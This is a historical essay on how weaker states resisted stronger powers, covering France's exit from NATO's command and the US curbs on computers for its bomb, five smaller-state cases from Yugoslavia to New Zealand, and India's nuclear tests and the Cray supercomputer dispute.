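Historians disagree about how much credit Johnson deserves for the outcome. Some praise his patience. Others emphasise that Washington asked Britain to help defend NATO, and that the two governments worked together to defeat de Gaulle's challenge and use the crisis to strengthen the alliance. The timing supports the second account. Johnson sent de Gaulle's letter to the British, Italian and West German leaders on the evening it arrived. Eleven days later, all fourteen other members declared that the organisation was essential and that bilateral arrangements could not replace it. Prime Minister Harold Wilson wrote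 to Johnson on 29 March that NATO was vital to Britain's safety and must continue.

The two accounts are compatible, because one is about how Washington treated France and the other is about how it kept the other allies from following. Johnson could be polite to de Gaulle partly because the other allies stayed. He might well have responded differently if West Germany had announced the same decision a month later. The French case is therefore good evidence that one ally could leave the command without losing much, but weaker evidence that several could have.

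### Refusing computers for the French bomb

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) directed American agencies not to help France build nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them. The ban covered equipment, information and joint research, and it applied to dealings between companies as well as governments. Agencies had to block anything likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French programme, or to identify the United States as a major supplier.

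The memorandum made an exception for countries whose nuclear forces were part of a NATO force and followed NATO plans. Britain had accepted such terms when it arranged to buy Polaris missiles. France could presumably have had more help by integrating its weapons, but de Gaulle refused. Washington was therefore already withholding technology two years before France left the command in 1966, so it did not need a new penalty then.

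The United States did not withhold everything. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, written late in 1964, recommended approving a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. Rusk thought the uranium would make little difference to the French programme, and that refusing would look like breaking a firm commitment because the United States had promised such supplies in a 1959 agreement. He was less sure about two computers that American firms wanted to sell to France, because no agreement between the governments covered them.

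Weapons designers use large computers to calculate how a bomb's materials will behave as they are compressed and heated, which saves time and test explosions. In an exchange of letters between Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler and French finance minister Michel Debré, Washington eventually made explicit that France could not have advanced American computers for designing nuclear weapons. Fowler cited American policy and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1975 two of Henry Kissinger's aides, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, examined the legal argument again in *Cooperation with France* and saw little basis for reading the treaty as a ban on selling computers.

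### Building a substitute

De Gaulle's government responded in July 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry. It put public money into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique. Robert Galley, who had come from France's Atomic Energy Commission, ran the government office in charge.

The planners had wanted a self-supporting commercial computer industry. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, describes how the state instead became the industry's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In the end the industry resembled a state arsenal, in which the government funds and buys most of what is made. The plan also did not free the bomb designers from American suppliers. In the mid-1970s they were still using American computers and trying to buy a larger one.

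France nevertheless exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, over an atoll in the South Pacific, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. Britain had taken about five years, and China less than three. The refusals may have slowed France down. But China had much less access to Western computers and still tested a hydrogen bomb before France did, so a shortage of computers can hardly be the main reason France took so long.

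At most, then, Washington delayed a French hydrogen bomb. The Plan Calcul was a disappointing substitute for the American computer industry, but France could build the bomb without matching that industry, as long as it had enough computing power, physicists, test sites and a government willing to pay for them.

### Secret help, in small amounts

President Richard Nixon reversed the policy without announcing it. He and Kissinger, then his national security adviser, thought a more effective French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. According to *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011), French officials asked in December 1969 for help with missiles, and Nixon decided to be "forthcoming" after meeting President Georges Pompidou two months later.

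American help was limited at first. The French wanted more reliable rocket engines, tougher material for warheads re-entering the atmosphere and a navigation system that took its bearings from the stars. The Pentagon refused to provide the navigation system because it could have made French missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet weapons. In 1971 the Nixon administration agreed to help with nuclear safety and the reliability of existing missiles, but not with developing new ones. France told the Americans that the assistance saved it "time and money", according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*.

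In 1973 Galley, by now defence minister, asked the Americans for more help, including "negative guidance" on warheads. American law prohibited officials from handing over weapon designs, so the French would describe their plans and the Americans would tell them if their approach was wrong. It is unclear when, or to what extent, the Americans did this. In 1975 an American official told the French that the law prevented it, although former officials later said that the Americans had given such guidance.

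Nixon told Pompidou in June 1973 that his offer carried no "political price", but Kissinger hoped to use French ambitions to keep European countries from uniting against American policy. He wanted to give Galley only enough to keep him asking. In February 1975 he said that the United States should "dribble this out" to look helpful while keeping "control and leverage", according to the U.S. State Department's *France, 1973–1976*.

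American officials had already tried to use the programme to put pressure on France. In March 1974, after France had opposed American plans at an energy conference in Washington, the Pentagon prepared to hold off new projects and slow existing ones. But one official noted that French leaders did not consider the safety work particularly valuable. The threat to withhold help was therefore weak for safety work, but probably stronger for the next generation of missiles. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford expanded the programme to include protecting missiles and warheads from attack.

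The old ban on computers for weapons design remained. In 1974 Kissinger had told the French that he would consider sympathetically their request for a CDC 7600, a very powerful computer made by the American firm Control Data. When they ordered one, IBM protested because the US government had told it not to pursue a similar sale. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt suggested approving one large computer and letting the French choose the supplier, but Kissinger declined to ask Ford for approval at that stage.

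He changed his mind the following year. His *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976) argued that refusing the computer would offend France and slow its programme somewhat, but would not stop it. The French could try to combine several less advanced American computers they already owned. Kissinger proposed an exception to the 1964 directive, which would otherwise stay in force, and suggested telling President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing about it after satisfactory talks during his state visit. Ford did not mark a choice on the memorandum.

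Ten years after the Plan Calcul began, a French president still had to raise the purchase of a single computer with the American president. American power over the sale was close to arbitrary in Lovett's sense, because the governing directive was classified, officials had given two American companies different answers about it, and the American president could make an exception whenever it suited his diplomacy. But France already had a working hydrogen bomb, so it would lose only some time and money if he refused.

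### The return in 2009 and how far France escaped

Dillon was right that France might come back, but its return took much longer than he expected. De Gaulle resigned in 1969, and the next four presidents all kept France outside the integrated command. Nicolas Sarkozy brought it back in 2009. France still kept its nuclear weapons under national control and stayed out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the committee in which the other allies discuss nuclear policy.

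Those who think France escaped American leverage can point out that it chose its own terms and kept to them for 43 years. It removed a foreign military presence that the United States wanted to keep, overrode agreements that Washington considered binding and paid about a quarter of the resulting claim. It also built a hydrogen bomb despite an American policy meant to hinder it, and Washington then offered help. Sarkozy's decision to return does not count against this reading, because nobody forced him to make it. Since France could leave, stay away for decades and rejoin when it liked, it has a good claim to have been free of American control.

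The opposing view is that France gave up only the parts of the alliance it did not need. By 1966 most of its forces were already outside NATO's command. It stayed in the treaty, kept its troops in Germany and still benefited from the American troops there. Its weapons designers used American computers, and its missile engineers sought the Pentagon's help within four years of the withdrawal. On this view, France changed how it depended on the United States and let others pay for much of its security.

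The second reading describes the military facts better, but it proves less about leverage than it seems to. Pansardi suggests that power may consist in controlling something the weaker party can't get elsewhere, but the stronger party must also be able to withhold it from that party alone. France depended heavily on American protection, but Washington could not easily remove it from France alone, so threatening to do so was of little use. Kissinger tried to bargain with computers and missile advice, which were easy to withhold.

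France was free of American command but still exposed to some American pressure over technology, and its own bomb made that pressure tolerable. It never lost American protection, so how it would have fared alone is unknown. West Germany, which a Soviet army would have reached first, could not have sent American troops home, as France had, and still counted on them to fight between it and the Soviets.

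## Smaller states that defied a protector, 1948 to 1987

Most states lack the atomic bombs and permanent seats on the UN Security Council that Britain and France had when they defied Washington. Between 1948 and 1987, five smaller countries also each defied a much stronger one. Yugoslavia, Iceland and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, though Yugoslavia suffered a good deal for it. Guatemala and Hungary lost their governments, and in Guatemala the United States organised the overthrow.

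### Yugoslavia after 1948

Marshal Tito's communists won Yugoslavia largely with their own partisan army, and the Soviet troops who helped them take Belgrade in 1944 did not stay. Tito copied the Soviet system but would not let Moscow run his army, police or foreign policy. In March 1948 the Soviet Union recalled its military advisers, complaining that they were "surrounded by an uncomradely attitude". Tito replied that Moscow could recall them whenever it chose but its reasons amazed him, according to the letters in Seventeen Moments' *Yugoslav Exception* (1948). In June the Cominform, a Moscow-led association of communist parties, expelled the Yugoslavs.

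Stalin hoped that the Yugoslav party would replace Tito. When it did not, he imposed a trade blockade. The Soviet bloc had accounted for about half of Yugoslavia's foreign trade, and by 1950 it had cut that trade to practically nothing. US State Department records show that the officials who drafted a plan of assistance in 1951 blamed the country's economic crisis partly on this blockade, and also on wartime destruction, poor incentives for farmers and a lack of competent managers and technicians.

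The United States wanted Yugoslavia to survive as a communist state outside Soviet control. In 1949 American officials argued that Tito should have whatever credits would keep his regime "from foundering". According to the US State Department, they advised against making the money conditional on political concessions, though they hoped to draw him towards the West when they could. The first loan that year was only $20 million. TIME's *Yugoslavia the Cold Eye* put American aid since 1948 at more than $1.5 billion by the time Tito recognised East Germany in 1957, an average of about $170 million a year.

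The aid also gave Washington some leverage. After Tito recognised East Germany, the State Department announced that it was "reappraising" future aid, though it let existing shipments continue. *Under the Iron Heel of Western Financial Institutions* argues that dependence on Western loans after 1948 contributed to Yugoslavia's collapse and the war that followed. The forty-year span weakens that explanation, and so does the timing of the foreign debt, much of which Yugoslavia ran up in the 1970s. Tito did exchange one dependence for another, but the new one was looser because his new creditors did not try to choose his ministers.

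Historians dispute whether Stalin meant to invade Yugoslavia. An invasion would have been difficult, since the country was mountainous, many of its soldiers had recently fought a guerrilla war, and Western supplies could reach it through its Adriatic ports. Tito also jailed thousands of suspected Soviet sympathisers, many of them on a prison island, so Moscow had few people left inside the country to work with. After Stalin died, his successor Nikita Khrushchev flew to Belgrade in 1955 to make peace. The Soviet Union resumed trade with Yugoslavia, which stayed out of the Soviet alliance.

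### Guatemala, 1954

Jacobo Árbenz won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950 and passed a land reform two years later. The government could take uncultivated land from large estates, give it to peasants and pay the owners in bonds for the value they had declared for tax. The United Fruit Company, an American firm and the country's largest landowner, had declared very low values, so it stood to receive little compensation. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million for land the company had lost on the Pacific coast, more than ten times what Guatemala was offering.

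Historians disagree over whether the United States acted mainly for the company or mainly from fear of communism. Guatemalan communists had helped design the reform, and Árbenz consulted them. After the United States had refused for years to sell Guatemala arms, a shipload arrived from Czechoslovakia in May 1954, and American officials treated it as proof of Soviet influence. Unlike Yugoslavia, Guatemala had found no rival patron that could sustain it, only a distant arms supplier, and the purchase made its position worse.

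By then the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was well into an operation to remove Árbenz. It armed a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, supplied them with aircraft and ran a radio station to frighten the government. The CIA and the exiles also drew up lists of Guatemalans to kill and others to imprison or exile. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, has published a version of these lists, but the CIA deleted every name from it, so outsiders cannot check what happened to the people listed.

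The exiles crossed the border on 18 June and made little progress. Guatemala appealed to the Security Council, but the United States kept the complaint off the agenda while Britain and France abstained. Árbenz resigned on 27 June.

*Secret History* (Cullather and Gleijeses, 1999) is the CIA's once-classified account of its operation against Árbenz, which Nick Cullather wrote as a historian on the agency's staff. In a passage reproduced by the College of Wooster, Cullather calls it an "Agency legend" that air raids and propaganda made Árbenz lose his nerve. Árbenz's own officers forced him out, and many of them feared that American troops would come next if they beat Castillo Armas.

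If that is right, the prospect of an American invasion decided the outcome in Guatemala, though no invasion took place. Pettit's definition of domination covers such unused power.

Cullather writes that by late April 1954, official decrees and gangs of thugs had all but ended freedom of speech and assembly under Árbenz. This repression hardly explains American policy, since Washington went on to support harsher governments in Guatemala. Castillo Armas reversed most of the land reform. A civil war began in 1960 and killed around 200,000 people over 36 years. The coup was not the war's only cause, but it had removed the most promising peaceful route to reform.

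### Hungary, 1956

Soviet divisions were based in Hungary, which belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the military alliance Moscow founded in 1955. On 23 October 1956, a few days before the Suez invasion, an uprising began in Budapest. Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, became prime minister. Within about a week he had accepted a multi-party system and was demanding that all Soviet troops leave.

On 31 October the Soviet newspaper Pravda published an offer to negotiate over those troops. CIA director Allen Dulles called it a "miracle", according to Byrne (2002). But on the same day the Soviet leaders changed their minds and decided to crush the revolt. Khrushchev told them that leaving Hungary would give "a great boost to the Americans, English, and French", according to the *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956) in the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

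Nagy announced Hungary's exit from the pact a day later. Horváth, in *Once Again Sovereignty*, writes that Nagy asked the Soviet ambassador, Yuri Andropov, why fresh troops were crossing the border, and warned that Hungary would withdraw unless they stopped. An hour after Andropov left, the Hungarian foreign ministry told his embassy that Hungary was withdrawing immediately. Nagy also declared the country neutral and asked the UN for help.

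The formal exit therefore cannot explain the original decision to invade, though it may have confirmed it. An editor's note to the Soviet leadership's discussions of 1 November, in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, lists the exit among several developments that may have changed minds in Moscow, along with the demand for troops to leave and the Anglo-French attack on Egypt. Byrne adds that Soviet leaders feared for neighbouring communist governments. They had just put up with Władysław Gomułka in Poland, who challenged Moscow's control but kept the communist system, whereas Hungary seemed about to abandon both.

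The Soviets went on negotiating while they prepared the attack. On 3 November their generals proposed to start withdrawing on the 12th and finish by the end of January. Hungary's new defence minister, Pál Maléter, went to a Soviet base that night to settle the details. As he began to speak, the Soviet security chief came in with eight men carrying submachine guns and arrested the delegation.

By Horváth's count, 60,000 soldiers from 17 Soviet divisions took part in the operation that began the next morning. The Hungarian high command ordered its troops not to resist, so civilians with rifles and petrol bombs did most of the fighting.

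More than 2,500 people died and nearly 20,000 were injured, according to Horváth. Half of the civilians who died in Budapest were under 30. The Soviet defence ministry listed 655 of its own dead and 67 missing, a total that roughly matches the more than 700 Soviet deaths given in a Pentagon history released by the National Security Archive. The new government under János Kádár executed 229 people for taking part, although the Pentagon history also cites an estimate as high as 600. Nearly 200,000 Hungarians fled. Of the 26,621 people convicted in the reprisals, three in ten had crossed the border illegally, helped others to do so or failed to report it.

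President Eisenhower gave the rebels no military help. Byrne writes that Eisenhower had concluded he could do little without risking a world war. Radio Free Europe, which the CIA ran, nevertheless led some rebels to think that Western support was coming, and even gave them tactical advice. Hungary eventually outlasted Soviet dominance, but it got out of the pact only when the alliance dissolved in 1991, 35 years after the revolt.

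### Iceland, 1975–76

Iceland had about 220,000 people, no army and an economy that depended on fish. It also had an American base at Keflavík, from which the United States watched Soviet movements in the North Atlantic. In *To the Edge of Nowhere*, Jóhannesson (2004) calls the relationship a marriage of convenience. Many Icelanders resented the foreign troops, and some Americans thought Icelanders were opportunists.

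In 1975 Iceland extended its fishing limit from 50 to 200 nautical miles. British trawlers kept fishing, Icelandic coastguards cut their nets loose, and on 25 November Britain sent in the Royal Navy. Frigates and coastguard vessels spent much of the winter ramming each other. In January 1976 the two prime ministers discussed a two-year deal with a British catch of 65,000 tons, but Iceland's junior coalition party rejected it. In February Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. Guðmundsson (2006), in *The Cod and the Cold War*, notes that no other NATO member broke off relations with an ally during the Cold War.

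Iceland could not defeat the Royal Navy, but it could make the dispute damaging to the rest of NATO. Protesters, including local leaders of the governing parties, barricaded the roads to Keflavík and demanded that Iceland leave the alliance and expel the Americans. The largest party in the government officially treated fishing and defence as separate matters. When that failed, its politicians made thinly veiled threats.

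Weakness at home had helped Icelandic leaders bargain before. In 1960, during an earlier fishing dispute, Prime Minister Ólafur Thors told Harold Macmillan that he agreed with him entirely but could not give way, because the communists would take over if he did.

For months the United States stayed out of the dispute. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger refused to lease gunboats to Iceland, and American diplomats would not say who was right. At a NATO meeting in Oslo in May 1976, the United States pressed Britain to settle. Britain accepted a limit of thirty trawlers for six months, after which its nearly 570 years of fishing off Iceland would end.

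Guðmundsson doubts that the base explains everything. By May it was clear that a UN conference would adopt 200 miles as a general rule, and Britain expected to claim such a zone itself, which meant abandoning the principle it was defending. British leaders had also told the West German chancellor that the allies overrated Iceland's military importance. The threat to Keflavík probably influenced Washington, Bonn and Oslo more than it directly influenced London.

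Iceland also had no rival patron to turn to. The Soviet Union became a major customer soon after the British fishing industry shut out Icelandic fish in 1952. But in 1976 the Soviet ambassador told an Icelandic diplomat that everyone would benefit from a settlement. The diplomat guessed that Moscow feared some Warsaw Pact members would leave their own alliance if Iceland left NATO.

Like Egypt at Suez, Iceland beat a middling power with American help, so its success is weak evidence that it could have defied the United States itself. Its leverage also depended on the Soviet naval threat. In 2006 the Americans closed their base in Iceland on their own initiative, and some Icelanders thought their government should have been able to prevent it, according to CEPA's *How Should the US Treat Greenland*. American patrol aircraft returned regularly after 2014, when Russian submarines were again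 a concern.

### New Zealand from 1984

David Lange's Labour government took office in 1984 promising to keep nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships out of New Zealand's ports. Hanson explains in *Trouble in the Family* that the policy kept out most US Navy ships because the Navy would not say which ones carried nuclear weapons. Early in 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer.

New Zealand, Australia and the United States signed the ANZUS defence treaty in 1951, and Lange said he did not want to break it. American officials worried more about the example New Zealand would set than about access to its ports. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* reports that Secretary of State George Shultz thought an exception for New Zealand would weaken unity with every other American ally.

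Washington cut New Zealand off from some of the most important parts of the alliance in less than a month, without disturbing its links with Australia, according to The Press' *A.N.Z.U.S. framework intact and N.Z. punished* (1986). In August 1986 it formally suspended a security commitment that had lasted 34 years (*U.S. suspends treaty tie*, Papers Past). New Zealand responded by making the ban law in 1987.

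The United States could stop protecting New Zealand without exposing other allies, which it could not do with France, but the threat to do so still failed. New Zealand could manage without the guarantee because its nearest large neighbour, Australia, was more than a thousand miles away and no hostile power was close enough to invade.

Lange told an interviewer that New Zealand would be "absolutely vulnerable" if America cut off its exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Zealand Warns U.S. of Peril to ANZUS Ties*. Washington did not use this leverage because it still considered New Zealand a friend and did not want to punish it too harshly, according to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*.

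France was less restrained, and obstructed some of New Zealand's exports after New Zealand imprisoned two French agents for bombing the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in 1985. A UN-brokered settlement moved the agents into French custody in 1986. New Zealand could probably have resisted American trade pressure for a while, but the French episode suggests that it would have hurt.

Australian ministers complained that the policy damaged their country's security and would further weaken New Zealand's declining forces, according to cabinet papers described by the New Zealand Herald. Relations with Washington then improved slowly. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, visited and eased restrictions on New Zealand's warships at American bases. Kristensen (2012), in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*, welcomed this as the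 end of a policy dating from the Reagan years. An American destroyer visited in 2016, after the prime minister had satisfied himself that it complied with the ban, which New Zealand never repealed.

### What separated the escapes from the failures

| Case | Lever | What the weaker state did | What it paid | What seems to have decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, from 1948 | Soviet-bloc blockade and military threats | Kept its leaders and borrowed from the West | Lost its eastern trade for several years, then relied on Western aid | Tito controlled the army and police, and the United States paid |
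| Guatemala, 1954 | Arms embargo, then a CIA-backed invasion by exiles | Pressed on with land reform and bought arms from Czechoslovakia | Lost its elected government and most of the reform | The army abandoned Árbenz, and nobody came to help |
| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet divisions, many already in the country | Declared neutrality and left the Warsaw Pact | More than 2,500 dead, mass reprisals, nearly 200,000 refugees | Moscow was willing to fight and Washington was not |
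| Iceland, 1975–76 | British frigates | Cut nets, broke off relations and threatened the base | Damaged ships and some months of disruption | Allied pressure on Britain and a change in the law of the sea |
| New Zealand, from 1984 | Loss of the American security guarantee | Banned nuclear ships and kept the ban | Reduced military cooperation for nearly 30 years | No enemy nearby, and no American trade penalties |

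A rival patron mattered most for Yugoslavia, which might well have collapsed without American money. But a rival to the hegemon did not always help. The United States was as hostile to Moscow in 1956 as in 1949, but it did not help Hungary as it had helped Yugoslavia. Lending to Yugoslavia carried a modest risk, while defending Hungary might have started a nuclear war. New Zealand escaped without a rival patron because it could do without what it had given up.

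The issue at stake better explains why some states succeeded and others failed. New Zealand wanted to keep out some ships and Iceland wanted fishing rights, and neither proposed to change sides. Washington thought Guatemala was changing sides, and Moscow thought the same of Hungary, with better reason. Yugoslavia fits this explanation less well, since it left the Soviet bloc altogether and survived, although it stayed communist.

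The best explanation for all five cases is whether the stronger state could replace the disobedient government and accept the consequences. The Soviet Union had troops in Hungary and found Kádár to lead a new government. The United States found enough frightened officers in Guatemala. Stalin looked for such people in Yugoslavia but failed to find them.

In 1956, two years after the Guatemalan coup, Iceland formed a government that included ministers from a party friendly to Moscow and planned to revise the treaty covering the American base. On paper, this threatened American security more directly than Guatemala's land reform had, but Washington did not overthrow the government. The United States had good reasons not to attack a NATO member, and Iceland had no army whose officers might have staged a coup.

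This explanation is based on only five cases, so it could easily be wrong, and it is hard to separate from geography. Hungary shared a border with the Soviet Union, and Guatemala's neighbours let the exiles use their territory. Distance and difficult terrain make a government harder to replace, and they also make other kinds of pressure less effective.

It is harder to judge how much the hegemon's character mattered. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 was much bloodier than anything the United States did to a NATO or ANZUS ally. Someone who expects a democratic hegemon to be more tolerant can fairly cite France, which left NATO's military command, and New Zealand, which closed its ports to nuclear ships. But the Eisenhower administration, which condemned the invasion of Hungary, had overthrown Guatemala's elected government two years earlier. The Soviet Union also did not always use force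 to keep an ally. Albania broke with Moscow in 1961, found a patron in China and formally left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 without being invaded, though it had no land border with any other pact member.

American democracy may well have protected allies that Washington regarded as fellow democracies, but it did not reliably protect a poor neighbour that Washington suspected of communism.

### Strong states make escape look easier

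Arguments that American dominance leaves room for resistance usually rest on the examples of Britain, France and India. All three were large countries with nuclear programmes and considerable diplomatic influence. These advantages helped them resist and also made their resistance famous, so a list of well-known cases will tend to include too many states that were strong enough to withstand a quarrel.

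A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20 strong states and 100 weak ones defy a hegemon, and 15 of the strong states and 25 of the weak ones succeed. Someone who studies only the strong states will report a success rate of 75%, but the rate for all 120 states is 33%.

Adding the five smaller states corrects some of the bias, but three successes out of five is still not a reliable estimate of the success rate. Historians remember Hungary because the invasion was so violent and the Cod War partly because it was so odd, and the sample still leaves out governments that gave in quietly. Larger datasets reduce this problem, though they have selection effects of their own.

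The bias also affects the claim that most states find American power tolerable. France's experience supports that claim only for France. Many Guatemalans in 1955 would have rejected it outright, and they had no way out like France's.

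## India, 1974 to 2008: nuclear tests, sanctions and acceptance

Like France, India built nuclear weapons against American wishes, but it was much poorer and had no alliance with the United States to protect it. Washington could withhold aid, loans and advanced technology. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and then held no tests for 24 years, although its leaders came close several times. It tested again in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions, most of which lasted only six months. By 2008 the United States had agreed that India could buy reactors and fuel abroad while keeping its nuclear weapons.

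### The 1974 test and the rules that followed

India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first atomic bomb two years later. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied under lax safeguards. The United States had provided the heavy water to run it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

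India's nuclear tests did not violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because India had refused to sign it. The treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to renounce them, which India considered discriminatory.

The test was probably disappointing. India claimed a yield of 15 kilotons, but seismic and other evidence suggested 2 to 8, according to Burr's (2013) introduction to a set of declassified American documents. India's weapons scientists therefore had a technical reason to want more tests.

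Other governments responded by restricting nuclear supplies. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. The US Congress barred aid to countries that sought certain nuclear technologies outside international safeguards, and tightened controls on nuclear exports. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) points out that India felt few immediate consequences because Congress passed these laws only after the test. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the later losses of aid and technology surprised India's leaders, who had not asked their foreign policy experts what to expect.

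India's leaders were more cautious about a second test. In 1982 or 1983 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one and changed her mind within a day. R. Venkataraman, her defence minister, later blamed international pressure (quoted in Morrow and Carriere, 1999, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*). Yet Fair found no evidence that Washington knew about the decision. If both are right, Gandhi gave way to pressure she expected but nobody had yet applied. She had reason to expect it, because India relied heavily on foreign aid and on loans from the IMF and the World Bank.

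### The Cray dispute and PARAM

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a supercomputer from Cray, the leading American maker. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) describes one that India received. The paper nevertheless begins by calling the Cray a machine "denied to India", and in a popular version of the story Washington refused and India built its own.

On 12 November 1987, a member of India's upper house asked whether India had been forced to settle for the XMP-14 because the United States was reluctant to sell the powerful XMP-24. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, replied that the United States had agreed to release the XMP-14 or an equivalent, but did not consider the larger XMP-24 releasable. He added that the XMP-14 met India's needs and used identical processors, though its capacity was lower (Rajya Sabha, 1987). A minister defending a purchase could be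 expected to call it adequate, but the record shows that Washington limited the sale and did not forbid it.

The machine went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994. Auerbach (1993), *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites an Indian newspaper report that Indian engineers who wanted to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles were turned away.

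India never received a second Cray supercomputer, which the company had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore at a price of $10 million. American officials argued for two years about how to stop India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

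India had meanwhile spent about the same amount, $10 million, developing its own supercomputer. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government-backed society, began selling the machine, called PARAM, in 1991. Its engineers linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers and divided each calculation among them, rather than trying to copy Cray's very fast and expensive processors. A PARAM could cost as little as $350,000. Auerbach reported in 1993 that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore, but far less powerful than Cray's best.

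PARAM freed India from conditions on use, so scientists could run nuclear or missile calculations without an American guard in the building. It was less suited to programs written for a Cray, because somebody had to rewrite them to split the work among many processors. India's weather centre tried this on three Indian machines. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version, said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran the centre that made PARAM, replied that the machine had met the benchmarks with a program designed for a different one. Bhasin was not neutral either, since he had moved to the company that was now selling Crays in India.

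The users' actions are better evidence than either man's statements. By 1996 Washington had relaxed its controls and the weather centre reportedly planned to buy an advanced Cray. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computer for nuclear work, wanted one too. A former PARAM scientist told Martin and Raghuram he feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own machines once they had Crays, and that Washington might then refuse them the next model.

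Each side claimed success. Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against proliferation, thought the policy was vindicated because it had forced India to make do with a weaker machine. A Cray manager complained that Washington had created a competitor. Like France's programme to replace American computers, PARAM did not match what the Americans could sell, but it was good enough to make their refusal less harmful. It also depended on ordinary components, which American controls did not stop India from buying in quantity.

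### The test that did not happen in 1995

In May 1995 the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely, and governments were negotiating a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) that would ban all nuclear explosions. Fair argues that this frightened India's nuclear establishment, which had assumed it could always test later. The effort to prevent testing therefore gave India a reason to test sooner, since waiting five years might bring harsher consequences.

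Late that year American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran. Analysts had trouble interpreting some cables that might have connected instruments to a device underground. On 10 December the State Department sent instructions for a formal protest. Ambassador Frank Wisner showed Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph and warned that a test would "backfire". President Clinton telephoned Rao, and American officials asked Japan to object as well. The New York Times broke the story on 15 December, and four days later India's foreign minister denied any plan to test.

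No test took place, but people disagree about whether American pressure was the reason. DNA reports that Krishnan Santhanam, the scientist in charge of the preparations, told an Indian television channel that apparent American pressure had put the test on hold. DNA dates the episode to 1994. Fair also thinks the American intervention was effective.

Shekhar Gupta, a journalist who knew many of the people involved, disagrees. In ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary*, first published in 2006, he argues that Rao never firmly planned to test. Studies Rao had commissioned predicted severe sanctions and rising prices just before an election. India was still recovering from near-bankruptcy in 1991 and depended on international lenders. Gupta adds that the scientists did not yet have a hydrogen bomb ready, and that Rao could not expect a second chance to test one.

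A more elaborate theory, also drawing on Gupta, is that Rao wanted the Americans to see the preparations so that he could display India's capability during the CTBT talks, appear to give in and gain time for the hydrogen bomb. Vinay Sitapati discusses all these theories in an extract from his biography of Rao, published by Scroll.in. He considers it clear that Rao ordered preparations in late November. He thinks American pressure cannot explain why Rao again considered testing only a few months later, when the likely sanctions were much the same.

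This objection is weaker than it looks. Rao told his scientists to be ready on 8 May 1996, when voting had ended and the results were two days away. Sanctions would have hurt India as much then as in December, but they could no longer lose Rao votes. He called off the preparations when he lost. But he had also asked for another economic study in February, so the election cannot have been his only concern.

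American officials were unsure at the time. Robert Rochlin, a US government scientist, wrote in December that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States did not have enough leverage to change his mind on its own. By 24 January the State Department's intelligence bureau thought a test unlikely, partly because Rao wanted to avoid sanctions and continue his economic reforms. Its analyst Ghitelman thought it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising a test (*State Department Telegram 012545 to Intsum Collective*, 1996).

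The evidence that Rao feared sanctions is stronger than the evidence that the photograph or the telephone call changed his mind. Gupta's account describes American leverage working before any American official had spoken to Rao about testing, although it is often cited as evidence that India did not give in to pressure.

### Hiding the work in 1998

Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became prime minister in March 1998. His party had promised to reconsider India's nuclear policy. He had ordered a nuclear test in 1996, during an earlier government that lasted less than two weeks, but withdrew the order because he expected to lose a confidence vote. India carried out five tests at Pokhran on 11 and 13 May 1998.

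India had learned from the American protest of 1995 what the satellites could detect. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how the Indians used this knowledge. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn. They put netting over the shafts and covered cables with sand and plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site.

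India also prepared a small missile test on the other side of the country and brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of a larger missile. American satellites reportedly concentrated on that site. Indian officials assured American officials that there would be no surprises.

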